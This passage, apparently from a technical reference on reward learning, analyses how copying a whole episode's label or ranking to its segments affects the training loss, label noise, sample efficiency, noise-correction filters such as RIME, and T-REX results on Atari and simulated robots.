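Copying labels also changes what the training loss asks for. Let y be the label that all K segments of an episode share, $f_k$ the model's score for segment k, and $\bar f$ the mean of those scores. Each error splits into two parts, $y-f_k=(y-\bar f)+(\bar f-f_k)$. When we square this and average over the segments, the cross term disappears because the deviations $\bar f-f_k$ add up to zero:

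$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K (y-f_k)^2=(y-\bar f)^2+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K (f_k-\bar f)^2$$

The term on the left is the copied-label loss. The first term on the right is a whole-trajectory loss, written with averages instead of sums, and the second is the variance of the scores within the episode. Copying labels is therefore the same as fitting whole episodes with a penalty, of weight 1, for giving segments of the same episode different scores.

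In the ten episodes above, with y = R/20 as the label, the correct rewards have a whole-trajectory loss of zero. Their copied-label loss is 0.024, because A's segment differs so much from its neighbours. The scores that best fit the copied labels have a copied-label loss of 0.0006, about a fortieth of that. Training on copied labels would move the model away from the correct rewards even if it started there.

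Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved this relation between the two losses in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, for data that companies release only as group averages to protect privacy. For example, an advertiser might learn what share of a group installed an app, but not which people did. Their lemma has the wrong constant in front of the penalty, but this doesn't affect their later results, which use the difference between the two losses directly.

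They then calculated how far each loss leaves a linear model from the truth. Each response is a weighted sum of d independent features plus noise of variance σ², the true weights have a squared length of 1, and the n samples fall into random bags of size K. As n and d grow with ψ = n/d samples per feature, the expected squared error of the estimated weights approaches the sum of two parts:

| Loss | Squared bias | Variance |
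|---|---|---|
| Whole bag | 0 | σ²/(ψ/K − 1) |
| Copied labels | (1 − 1/K)(1 + (2 − ψ)/(K(ψ − 1))) | σ²/(K(ψ − 1)) |

For bags of five and ten samples per feature, the whole-bag loss has no bias and a variance of σ². Copied labels have a squared bias of 0.8 × (1 − 8/45) = 0.658 and a variance of σ²/45. If σ² = 0.1, the total errors are 0.10 for the whole-bag loss and 0.66 for copied labels. If σ² = 2, they are 2.00 and 0.70. Copied labels do better when σ² exceeds about 0.67, because the reduction in variance is then larger than the squared bias.

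Most of that bias is only attenuation, though. In random bags the other members are unrelated to a given instance, so the estimated weights come out at about a fifth of their true size, which alone gives a squared error of (4/5)² = 0.64. A reward model's scale doesn't matter, so a fairer comparison multiplies the estimates by five. A short calculation, original to this reference, treats the other members of the bag as extra noise and gives an error of

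$$\frac{(K-1)+K\sigma^2}{\psi-1}$$

In the example this is 0.44 + 0.56σ², which improves on the whole-bag loss whenever σ² exceeds 1. The bags must be random to rule out companions like A and B, whose effect no rescaling can undo.

The penalty's weight can also lie between 0 and 1. Javanmard and colleagues tried this with a neural network that predicted house prices in Boston. The network did best without the penalty when bags held 80 homes and with the full penalty when they held 240, while intermediate weights worked best for sizes in between. The dataset has only 506 homes, so the largest bags left the network with hardly any labels, and strong smoothing was probably the safest option.

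*PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) lets the learner choose the bags. When the bags are random, attenuation again keeps the squared error of weights learned from copied labels from falling below (1 − 1/K)² times the squared length of the true weights, however large the dataset. When the bags group instances with similar expected responses, the error vanishes as the data grow. In a simulation with about a million samples, repeatedly regrouping the data this way gave the same test error as individual labels, even for bags of 64, while random bags did worse as they got larger. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues, 2024) analyzes bags that take the label of one randomly chosen member, and its bound on the error is also lowest when the members have similar labels.

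A reward learner can't rearrange bags in this way because each segment belongs to the episode it came from. The equivalent of a well-chosen bag is an episode whose quality is even throughout, so that the average label is nearly right for every segment.

### Sharing the return equally among steps

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, used copied labels to train agents that receive their return only at the end of an episode. Normally, an agent tries to maximise the expected return of its own trajectories. Gangwani and colleagues replaced each trajectory's return with an average over recorded trajectories that share at least one state-action pair with it, which smooths out the differences between trajectories. This is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward, in which each state-action pair earns the average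 return of the recorded trajectories that contain it. That reward is, up to a scale factor, the conditional average from the start of this section, applied to single steps.

On a small grid, the method can store a list of past returns for every state and action. A simulated robot almost never repeats a state and action exactly, so the method gives each step the return of its own episode, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The network that estimates future rewards averages these returns when it generalises between similar steps.

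The method worked far better than leaving the reward at the end. A standard algorithm, TD3, scored 235 on a one-legged hopping robot with the delayed reward and 2,981 with the shared one. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, it scored −123 with the delayed reward and 6,844 with the shared one. Another algorithm, SAC, scored 104 with the delayed reward and 160 with the shared one on a task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole. Random actions scored 90 on that task. All scores are averages over five runs.

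The delayed reward is a weak baseline, since an agent that receives no reward for hundreds of steps can hardly tell which actions helped. The results therefore show that dividing the reward equally is much better than not dividing it. The method is also well suited to running robots, because quality tends to be even within each of their episodes. The agent kept collecting new episodes too, which can correct scores like B's.

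Gangwani and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two decisions. The agent first chooses between actions a₁ and a₂, then between a₃ and a₄. The return is 3 for a₁ followed by a₄ and 1 for the other three combinations. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the average return is 2 for a₁ and a₄ and 1 for a₂ and a₃, so the agent learns the best combination.

A small change to the returns breaks this. Suppose a₁ earns 0 when a₃ follows and 3 when a₄ follows, while a₂ earns 2 either way. If the recorded player followed a₁ with a₃ half the time, a₁ averages 1.5 and a₂ averages 2. The agent therefore chooses a₂ and earns 2, although a₁ followed by a₄ would earn 3. The average for a₁ is higher only if a₄ follows it in more than two thirds of the episodes with a₁. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk, warning that "deceptive" rewards could trap the agent if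 the data come from a narrow range of behaviour, although they did not see this happen in their experiments. They also leave open whether the method always converges.

### Predicting the return from a few sampled steps

A range of compromises lies between equal shares and a whole-trajectory loss. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict an episode's return from M of its T steps, drawn at random. The network scores each sampled step, and the method multiplies the sum of the scores by T/M to estimate the return. The training loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the true return. They sampled steps to save computation, which is often why people use clips too.

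Sampling leaves the estimate correct on average but adds random variation, and a squared loss penalises variation. Ren and colleagues proved that the expected loss is

$$\mathcal L_M=\mathcal L_{\text{whole}}+\mathbb E\left[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\cdot\frac1M\left(1-\frac{M-1}{T-1}\right)\right]$$

where Var($\hat r$) is the variance of the step scores within an episode. This is the same penalty as before, now with an adjustable weight. With M = T, the weight is zero and only the whole-trajectory loss remains. With M = 1, the weight is 1 and the best score for a step is the average of R/T over the episodes that contain it, provided all episodes have the same length. For 1,000-step episodes, the weight falls to 0.12 at M = 8, 0.015 at M = 64 and 0.007 at M = 128. A fairly small sample thus removes nearly all of the pressure towards equal shares.

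Ren and colleagues tested M = 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 on simulated walking and running robots that received their reward at the end of the episode. Larger samples generally improved performance, but only marginally in most tasks. The largest values of M visibly helped only on Half-Cheetah, where episodes are longest on average because they never end early. Every training batch contained 256 steps, so it held 256 sampled sequences at M = 1 but only two at M = 128. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a weaker penalty from that of fewer episodes per batch.

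With M = 64, Ren and colleagues' method usually ended with better policies than equal sharing, which suggests that equal shares lose useful information even in these repetitive tasks. They also tested a version that subtracts an estimate of the variance penalty, leaving only the whole-trajectory loss. It learned more slowly in most tasks and reached worse policies. A slight preference for even scores therefore seems to select better step rewards from the many that fit the same returns.

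Cutting an episode into clips has a similar effect to increasing M, except that the steps in a clip are consecutive. A reward model that adds up step scores along a 50-step clip can separate A from B if both sometimes occur in the same clip. If A always happens early in the episode and B late, no clip will contain both, although a random sample of steps occasionally will.

### From returns to rankings

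The results so far apply to squared loss on numerical returns. T-REX and similar methods use only a ranking of episodes and train with the pairwise logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model. A closely analogous result holds for that loss.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of what this loss learns. It assumes unlimited comparisons, a model that can give every item its own score, pairs whose two members come independently from the same distribution, and a loss that reaches its minimum at finite scores. At the minimum, changing the score $\hat r(x)$ of an item x slightly makes no difference to the loss. This requires that

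$$\mathbb E_z\left[\Lambda\big(\hat r(x)-\hat r(z)\big)\right]=\mathbb E_z\left[P(x\succ z)\right]$$

where Λ is the logistic function and z a randomly drawn opponent. The left side is the model's average predicted chance that x wins, and the right side is the actual average. Since the left side rises with the score of x, the model ranks items by how often they win against a random opponent. In voting theory, this rule is the Borda count. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found the equation for data that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

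With inherited labels, a clip is labeled the winner whenever its episode wins. A model trained with logistic loss therefore ranks clips by the chance that their episode beats a randomly drawn one, which is the average percentile of the episodes they come from. A model trained with squared loss instead scores a clip by the average return of those episodes.

#### When the order survives

If segments are independent, a better segment improves its episode's chances against every other episode, so the reward model ranks segments correctly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version for "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but that the model doesn't see. Here the hidden context is the rest of the two episodes. Except for some unusual distributions, the learned order matches the order of expected values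 if the noise from the hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every item.

The logistic loss also shrinks the learned reward differences between segments. Suppose people judge whole episodes according to the Bradley–Terry model, and segment rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. With K = 20, the other 19 segments in each episode add noise with a total variance of 38 to the comparison. By a standard approximation, the learned difference between two segments is their true difference divided by √(1 + 38π/8), or about 4. This divisor grows roughly with the square root of K.

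Statisticians know this effect from other uses of logistic models. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) notes that leaving out a factor shrinks the coefficients of the remaining factors towards zero, even if the omitted factor is independent of them. *Making apples from oranges* describes a simulated medical trial in which a treatment multiplies a patient's odds of an outcome by 10, while another trait, unrelated to who gets the treatment, shifts the log-odds by anything from −10 to 10. If the analysis ignores the trait, averaging over patients gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. A larger trial would still give about 1.6, with less sampling error.

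#### When the order fails

A and B cause the same trouble as before. Suppose we pair random clips from the five episodes that earned a point with random clips from the five that didn't. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if winners and losers are drawn independently like this, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. The score of an item is

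$$\hat r(x)=\log\frac{\text{frequency of }x\text{ among winners}}{\text{frequency of }x\text{ among losers}}$$

up to a constant. Event B fills 4 of the 100 winning segments and 1 of the 100 losing ones, so its score is log 4 ≈ 1.39. Uneventful segments score log(91/99) ≈ −0.08. The model therefore predicts that a clip of B beats an uneventful clip 81% of the time, although neither earns anything. A never occurs among the losers, so its score grows without limit. With a whole-trajectory logistic loss, A's score also grows without limit, but B's settles at a finite value and becomes negligible by comparison.

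The simple formula requires separate pools of good and bad episodes. In a ranking of twelve episodes, clips from a middle episode beat clips from episodes ranked below it and lose to clips from those ranked above it, so winners and losers are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities come closest to the actual ones.

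The logistic loss can also misrank options that squared loss ranks correctly, because a percentile doesn't reflect the size of a win. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are always worth their number, and the rest are worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal chances. On average, option 0.9 is worth more than option 0.7. But option 0.7 beats a random opponent 80% of the time and option 0.9 only 50%, so pairwise training ranks 0.7 higher. Training with squared loss on the values would recover the averages and rank 0.9 higher. In the same way, training on inherited rankings will undervalue clips of a risky manoeuvre that usually loses the agent a little reward but sometimes gains it a lot.

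## When does more data cancel the errors?

More data cancels labelling errors if the errors are independent of one another and of what the clips show. Labels that clips inherit from whole trajectories violate both conditions to some degree. Extra labels help more slowly when errors depend on one another, and the reward model can stay wrong however much data it gets if errors depend on a clip's content.

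### Independent flips at a constant rate

Let p be the probability that clip x beats clip z when people compare the two directly. Suppose each label then has the same chance η of flipping, independently of all the others. The share of labels that favour x is

$$\tilde p=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$$

As long as η is below one half, this share rises with p. Halpern and colleagues showed that a model trained with the pairwise logistic loss ranks clips by their average win rate. Constant flips change every clip's average by the same linear function, so with unlimited data the scores keep the same order as without flips, but the gaps between them shrink. At η = 0.43, for example, even a clip that everyone prefers wins only 57% of its comparisons.

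The smaller gaps make learning more expensive. Flips shrink the distance between a win rate and one half by a factor of 1 − 2η, while the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels. Finding the same difference therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels:

| Flip rate η | 10% | 25% | 32% | 43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for each clean label | 1.6 | 4 | 7.7 | 51 |

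The last two columns are close to the flip rates calculated earlier for 20 segments per trajectory with persistent quality shares of 0.25 and zero. To illustrate the factor of 51, suppose 70% of people would prefer x to z. About 21 direct answers put the expected share two standard errors above one half. With 43% flips, the expected share falls to 52.8%, and reaching the same confidence takes about 1,270 labels. This is more than 51 times as many because the formula is exact only for close calls.

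Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a guarantee of the same form for yes-or-no labels. A classifier's excess error on correct labels is at most 1/(1 − 2η) times its excess error on the noisy ones. Excess error often falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, in which case guaranteeing the same excess error takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many noisy labels as correct ones.

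The guarantee requires a model flexible enough to represent the right answer. Menon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio (2008), who showed that linear models trained with common convex losses can perform close to random guessing even if labels flip independently at a constant rate. This doesn't always happen. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted.

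### Errors that depend on the label or the clip

Noise is class-dependent if one label is more likely to flip than the other. In a comparison, "x is better" and "z is better" trade places when we swap the clips, so showing them in random order removes the difference. The problem arises when people mark whole episodes as successes or failures. If a bad segment gets the label "good" with probability a, and a good segment gets the label "bad" with probability b, then a segment with probability p of being good gets the label "good" with probability

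$$\tilde p=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

If a + b is below 1, the segments keep their order, but the threshold between good and bad moves. The order matters more for a reward model. With a = 0.6 and b = 0, even segments that are certainly bad get the label "good" 60% of the time, so a classifier with a threshold of one half will call every segment good.

Feature-dependent noise can also change how clips rank. Suppose one clip has a 90% chance of being good and a 40% flip rate, and another has a 70% chance and a 10% flip rate. The first is labeled "good" 58% of the time and the second 66%, so the worse clip gets the higher score. For classification, but not for ranking, it is enough that both labels flip at the same rate and that this rate stays below one half for every instance. Menon and colleagues prove that the more common label for each instance then matches the one without noise.

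Comparisons have a similar weakness. Suppose clip X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. Labels are wrong 45% of the time in any pair that includes X and 5% of the time between Y and Z, so most labels are still right for each pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, X wins 55% of its comparisons, while Y wins 70% (45% against X and 95% against Z). A model that gives each clip a single score will therefore rank Y above X, even with infinitely many labels.

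If the flip rate for some kind of pair exceeds one half, most labels for those pairs will be wrong, and more data will make the model more likely to learn the wrong answer. This can happen with the recharging robots described earlier.

Errors that fall mainly on close calls are much less harmful. Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved if flips are most common where the correct label is most uncertain and become rarer as it gets clearer, provided the flip rates of the two labels also meet a condition on how they differ. Inherited labels have this property under the normal model, in which the flip rate falls steadily as the gap between two segments grows. They lose it when a segment occurs in good episodes for reasons other than its own merit, as event B does in the ten-episode example.

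### One segment from each episode

Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, identified a case in which copied labels are no worse than ordinary noisy labels. Bags follow the standard assumption, under which one positive instance is enough, and all instances in all bags come independently from the same distribution. For example, someone might mark every recording in which a robot falls over, and we want to find the segments that show a fall. The method has three steps:

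1. Take one segment at random from each episode and discard the rest.
2. Give this segment the episode's label.
3. Train on these segments with an algorithm that tolerates one-sided label noise, meaning errors in only one of the two labels.

A segment that shows a fall always gets a correct positive label. A segment without a fall gets a wrong positive label if any of the other K − 1 segments shows one. If each segment shows a fall with probability q, the chance of this is

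$$1-(1-q)^{K-1}$$

*Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) derives this rate in its discussion of Blum and Kalai's model. The rate is the same for every uneventful segment, and the errors are independent because each segment comes from a different episode. This is class-dependent noise with b = 0, so any kind of rule that an algorithm can learn efficiently from data with one-sided noise can also be learned from bags.

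The chance of a wrong label grows quickly with episode length. With q = 0.05 and 10 segments, 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37% of uneventful segments get a positive label, compared with 100% of segments that show a fall. With 100 segments, the figure for uneventful segments rises to 1 − 0.95⁹⁹ = 99.4%, so the difference is only 0.6 percentage points. Only about six in 1,000 episodes of this length have no fall, and they provide all the evidence about which segments are harmless.

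Here, an episode with 100 segments is ten times as long as one with 10. Cutting the same episode into more segments does much less harm, because each shorter segment is less likely to show a fall. If we cut each of the 10 segments into ten pieces, q drops to about 0.005, and the share of uneventful pieces with a positive label rises only from 37% to 40%.

Doran and Ray prove that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ, where γ is the smallest probability that a negative instance comes from a negative bag. In the example, γ is 0.63 with 10 segments and 0.006 with 100, so the longer episodes need about 100 times as many examples. The factor was squared for two-sided flips, but it isn't here because a negative label is always correct. To get this slower growth, a learner must fit every negative label perfectly and tolerate disagreements only on the positive ones, which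 can be computationally hard. For standard training methods, the number of examples that guarantees good ranking of instances grows with the fourth power of 1/γ, but this is an upper bound and the number actually needed may be far lower.

### When segments depend on one another

Independence is a poor assumption for the segments of a trajectory, since each segment starts where the last one ended. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, consider independence implausible for most bags, because a bag usually describes an object with internal structure.

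Without this assumption, learning can be computationally hard. Sabato and Tishby recount a 1998 proof by Auer and colleagues about rules that set an allowed range for each feature. If an algorithm could learn such rules from arbitrary bags in time polynomial in the bag size and the number of features, then randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists believe is possible. Linear rules are also hard, as Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) showed in *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces*. They proved that deciding whether any linear threshold rule agrees with a set of labelled bags is NP-complete once bags contain three instances.

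These are worst-case results about computing time. A more basic problem is that the labels may not contain enough information to tell positive instances from negative ones. Sabato and Tishby give the example of a dataset in which every bag includes both a positive and a negative instance. All the bags are positive, so their labels can't be used to tell the two kinds of instance apart.

Doran and Ray argue that the problem is hard because of negative instances that occur only in positive bags. Suppose we want to recognise spoons, but every photograph of a spoon also shows a fork, and no fork appears without a spoon. Then we can't tell from the photographs' labels which object is the spoon. If at least a share γ > 0 of forks appear without a spoon, copying each photograph's label to the objects in it marks every spoon positive but at most a share 1 − γ of the forks, so a model that learns these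 frequencies ranks spoons above forks. This holds even if the instances in a bag are dependent and the error rate varies between kinds of negative instance.

To test this, they trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on copied labels and compared it with four versions designed for bags. They used 45 datasets of images, newsgroup posts and birdsong, with known labels for individual instances. The score was the probability that a random positive instance ranks above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Copied labels had the best average rank of the five methods but failed badly on some datasets. On one set of newsgroup posts, copied labels scored 0.45, while two of the specialised methods scored 0.94.

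The result supports copying a trajectory's label to its segments when a single event decides that label. It applies less well to returns, because good segments also occur in losing episodes and the copied labels can then be wrong in both directions.

Sabato and Tishby give a different guarantee that holds however the instances in a bag depend on one another. The number of bags needed to learn to classify new bags grows only logarithmically with bag size. They also give an efficient algorithm that uses copied labels, provided there is an efficient method for learning from single instances with errors. In the version from their earlier paper, *Homogeneous Multi-Instance Learning with Arbitrary Dependence*, every instance takes its bag's label, and instances from positive bags get a weight of 1/K, so the K instances of a positive bag together count as much as one instance from a negative bag.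 This makes sense because only one of them may be truly positive. The algorithm trains on these instances and labels a new bag by its highest-scoring instance. Boosting then repeats the process with different weights on the bags and combines the resulting rules into a more accurate one.

This guarantee covers only whole-bag labels, while an agent depends on segment scores. Sabato and Tishby point out that learning to classify single instances is impossible in general, and give uniformly positive bags as an example.

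### More segments or more trajectories?

Blum and Kalai's method keeps only one instance per bag. In practice people keep them all. Doran and Ray did so because discarding the rest would have shrunk their datasets dramatically, and they accepted that the training examples would be correlated. Statisticians describe the cost of such correlation with an effective sample size. If n labels come from the same pair of trajectories and their errors have an average correlation of c, the total number of errors is as uncertain as if there were only

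$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,c}$$

independent labels. For positive c, this number can never exceed 1/c, however many segments we cut.

We can calculate c from the normal model, and the figures here are original to this reference. With 20 segments per trajectory and a persistent quality share of 0.25, errors in two segment pairs from the same two trajectories have a correlation of 0.036 if the pairs share no segment and 0.34 if they share one. If we use each segment once, the 20 labels are worth about 12 independent ones. If we use all 400 possible pairs, the average correlation is 0.065 and the labels are worth about 15 independent ones, so the extra 380 labels add about as much as three independent labels would.

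Mistakes in judging the trajectories make this worse because each one reverses every label taken from that pair. If people misjudge 10% of trajectory pairs, 20 labels are worth about 8 independent ones, and 400 are worth about 9.

These figures are for one pair of trajectories. Twelve episodes yield 66 pairs, but together these are less than 66 times as useful as one pair, because each episode appears in 11 of them. Adding twelve more episodes would raise the number of pairs to 276 and bring in new judgments with their own errors. If two events always occur together in the old episodes, new episodes can also show one without the other, which no amount of cutting up the old ones can do.

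The same dependence can make a reward model look better than it is. If the test segments come from the same trajectories as the training segments, a network can predict their inherited labels well by recognising each trajectory, for instance by its background, without having learned which behaviour is good. Holding out whole trajectories for testing prevents this.

### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate is known, we can adjust the training loss so that its average over noisy labels equals its average over clean ones. Natarajan and colleagues introduced a correction that works for any loss. For comparisons with a constant flip rate, it is

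$$\tilde\ell=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(\text{observed label})-\eta\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\eta}$$

Suppose the model puts A ahead of B by 2, which gives a normal logistic loss of 0.13 for the label "A is better" and 2.13 for the opposite label. At η = 0.43, the corrected losses are −6.02 and 8.27. If A is truly better, the first occurs 57% of the time and the second 43%, so they average 0.13, the same as the loss for a clean label. The correction restores the gaps between scores, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed because the corrected losses vary so much from label to label.

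Another danger with the logistic loss is that a network flexible enough to memorise individual pairs can push the corrected loss down without limit by making its scores more and more extreme. The corrected loss for a pair equals the normal loss minus η/(1 − 2η) times the model's lead for the labelled winner, and it keeps falling as that lead grows.

A safer option is to account for the errors in the model's predicted probabilities, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The model's probability for either answer then never falls below 5%, so no label has a loss above about 3, and a few badly wrong labels have less influence on training.

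*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out that most corrections of this kind need the error rates in advance, or extra assumptions and clean labels to estimate them. For inherited labels, a few hundred direct comparisons of segments would give a reasonable estimate of the average flip rate. But if the rate varies with what the clips show, using the average as a single η corrects some pairs too much and others too little, and it doesn't fix the kinds of pairs whose labels are wrong more often than right.

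### Soft labels and dropped pairs

A soft label sets the training target for the labelled winner to a probability, such as 0.57, instead of 1. If every pair has the same target, the scores move closer together but keep their order. Soft labels are more useful when they vary with the gap between the two trajectories. With 20 segments and a persistent quality share of 0.25, the earlier formula gives a target of 0.63 if one trajectory leads by half a standard deviation, and 0.90 if it leads by two standard deviations.

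A label from trajectories two standard deviations apart is worth about ten from trajectories half a standard deviation apart, using the same figures and the rule that a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2η)². Choosing pairs carefully can therefore help a lot, and dropping close pairs loses little information per label. Dropping them works less well if quality doesn't persist, and it can remove mid-ranked trajectories from the data, along with any behaviour that occurs only in them.

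Li and colleagues tested a version of this on the simulated two-legged walker, with errors that were more likely when two clips looked alike. They used the filter RIME and also gave less weight to similar pairs or removed them. When they knew the share of wrong labels and kept the corresponding share of least similar pairs, the agent consistently did better than with RIME alone. Keeping only the least similar half, without knowing the error rate, helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong. They acknowledge that knowing which kind of error to expect is a strong assumption. With inherited labels, a pair of clips can look completely different and still be labeled wrong, so removing similar pairs would leave many errors.

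### Letting the model find the errors

Filters use the reward model's predictions to decide which labels to trust. RIME (Cheng et al., 2024) keeps labels that agree well with the predictions and reverses some of those that disagree strongly. TREND (Huang et al., 2025) trains three reward models that select apparently clean labels for one another. According to Li et al., RIME works with up to 30% uniform errors and TREND with up to 40%, but TREND also needs demonstrations of the task.

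Using high loss to find wrong labels works best when errors are rare. Suppose one clip in each pair is clearly better and 10% of labels are wrong. A model that has learned the label frequencies predicts the better clip with probability 0.9. A correct label then has a loss of 0.11 and a wrong one has a loss of 2.30, so the errors are easy to spot. At a flip rate of 43%, the losses are 0.56 and 0.84, and ordinary variation between clips could easily hide that small difference.

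If the errors follow a pattern, a filter that targets high-loss labels can remove the correct ones. Suppose delivering parcels is better by our chosen standard, but 70% of inherited labels prefer a robot standing at a charger to one delivering parcels. A model that fits these labels well predicts a preference for the charger with probability 0.7. The 30% of labels that are correct have the higher loss, so the filter would discard or reverse them first.

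#### A test with feature-dependent errors

Li and colleagues' experiments are the most direct test of filters against patterned errors in preference learning. A script compared clips by their true reward, and the researchers reversed some of its answers. They used three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks (using a hammer, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). RIME received 1,000 comparisons each for the two-legged walker and HalfCheetah, and 4,000 for a four-legged robot. Each result is an average over five runs.

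Besides uniform errors, they tried eight error patterns on the walking and running tasks. Four used the causes described earlier: joint forces, close predicted scores, and similarity between clips, which they measured in two ways. Three more each combined close predicted scores with one of the other causes. The last, an adversarial pattern, placed errors where RIME was least likely to detect them.

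When 10% of labels were wrong, RIME's agents scored lower under a patterned error than under uniform errors in 83% of the combinations of task and pattern. The share was 46% at a 20% error rate, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. The worst failures occurred on HalfCheetah. The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, a standard method that doesn't correct for errors, when 40% of labels are wrong.

| Where the errors fall | RIME | PEBBLE |
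|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 |
| Similar clips | 270 | 231 |
| Large differences in joint forces | 114 | 135 |
| Close predicted scores | 2 | 188 |
| Similar clips with close predicted scores | 0.04 | 280 |

In the last row, RIME's agent learned essentially nothing, while PEBBLE's scored higher than it did with uniform errors. RIME's filter probably lets wrong labels through because neither label looks surprising when the model rates two clips about equally. However, the results varied widely between runs. PEBBLE's score of 280 has a standard deviation of 206.

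RIME also compares worst with other methods on HalfCheetah. When Li and colleagues tested it against three methods that have no filter, RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure counts against RIME. In the published averages under patterned errors, RIME beat PEBBLE in 10 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah, 20 of 28 on the walker and 24 of 28 on the four-legged robot. It also did far better in some robot-arm tasks. When 40% of the button-pressing labels were wrong because of differences in the arm's movement, RIME scored 2,907 and PEBBLE 252. The filter usually helped, but it could fail completely where an uncorrected method still learned something.

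Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to compare images from the tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the smallest model was wrong 46% of the time. If those errors were uniform, learning would take about 140 times as many labels as with clean ones. Yet the agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the researchers introduced uniform errors at the same rate. The model mostly confused images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, and these mistakes hardly affect the learned reward. A larger model was wrong 7% of the time, but in a single run its agent scored −158, compared with −22 with uniform errors.

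## What have experiments in games and robot control shown?

In Atari games and simulated running, agents trained on inherited labels have often outperformed the recordings they learned from, so the method can work. We can learn much less from these results about its drawbacks, because researchers have rarely trained a second reward model on the same rankings using whole episodes.

### Twelve ranked episodes

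Brown and colleagues brought the practice into deep reward learning in 2019 with T-REX. They first tested it on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant, which had to move forward as fast as possible. They recorded 1,000-step attempts by a partly trained agent, ranked between 9 and 40 of them by true return, and cut 5,000 random pairs of 50-step clips from them. In each pair, the clip from the higher-ranked attempt was labeled as better. A new agent then received the average score of five reward networks as its reward, plus a standard penalty for using too much force.

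In all three tests on HalfCheetah and all three on Hopper, the new agent travelled further than the best recording. On HalfCheetah, it learned to cover 46.9 units of distance from recordings that covered at most 12.5. On Hopper, it covered 15.8 units in its best test, and an agent trained on the true reward covered 15.9. It did worse on Ant, covering only 7.3 units with the better of two sets of recordings, while the best recording covered 54.6 and an agent trained on the true reward covered 182. The learned returns also followed the true ones less closely on Ant than on the other robots.

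Brown and colleagues ranked 12 full episodes for each of eight Atari games. In all but one game, they cut 6,000 pairs of clips from these episodes, with each clip 50 to 100 observations long. They masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't read them.

### The later clip always wins

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues first drew a clip from the worse episode, then one of equal length from the better episode that started at the same time or later. They found that this worked better than drawing clips from random points, but gave no figures for the difference. They suggested two reasons. The rule excludes comparisons between a late part of a worse game and an early part of a better one, where the inherited label is often wrong. It also encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

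The second effect has a drawback: if a network can tell from the screen how far a game has advanced, it can get nearly every training label right by preferring the later clip, without learning anything about the quality of play. When two episodes are equally long and start times are drawn uniformly from those the rule allows, the winning clip starts a quarter of an episode later on average. High accuracy on these labels is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned what separates good episodes from bad ones.

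The frames that the networks scored highest and lowest fit this concern. In Breakout, the highest-scoring frame showed many bricks destroyed and the lowest showed none. In Space Invaders, the highest showed every alien gone and the lowest showed the very start of a game. In both games, frames from late in a game look much like frames from successful play, so a reward for lateness can still train a good player. The rule should do more harm in a game where time passes whether or not the agent achieves anything.

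### How hard is it to beat the best recording?

The agent outscored the best of the 12 episodes in seven of eight games. The table compares this result with training on human rankings and with a control from the same group's next paper, in which an agent received +1 for every step it stayed in the game.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
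| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 (full episodes) | 0.03 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 624 |

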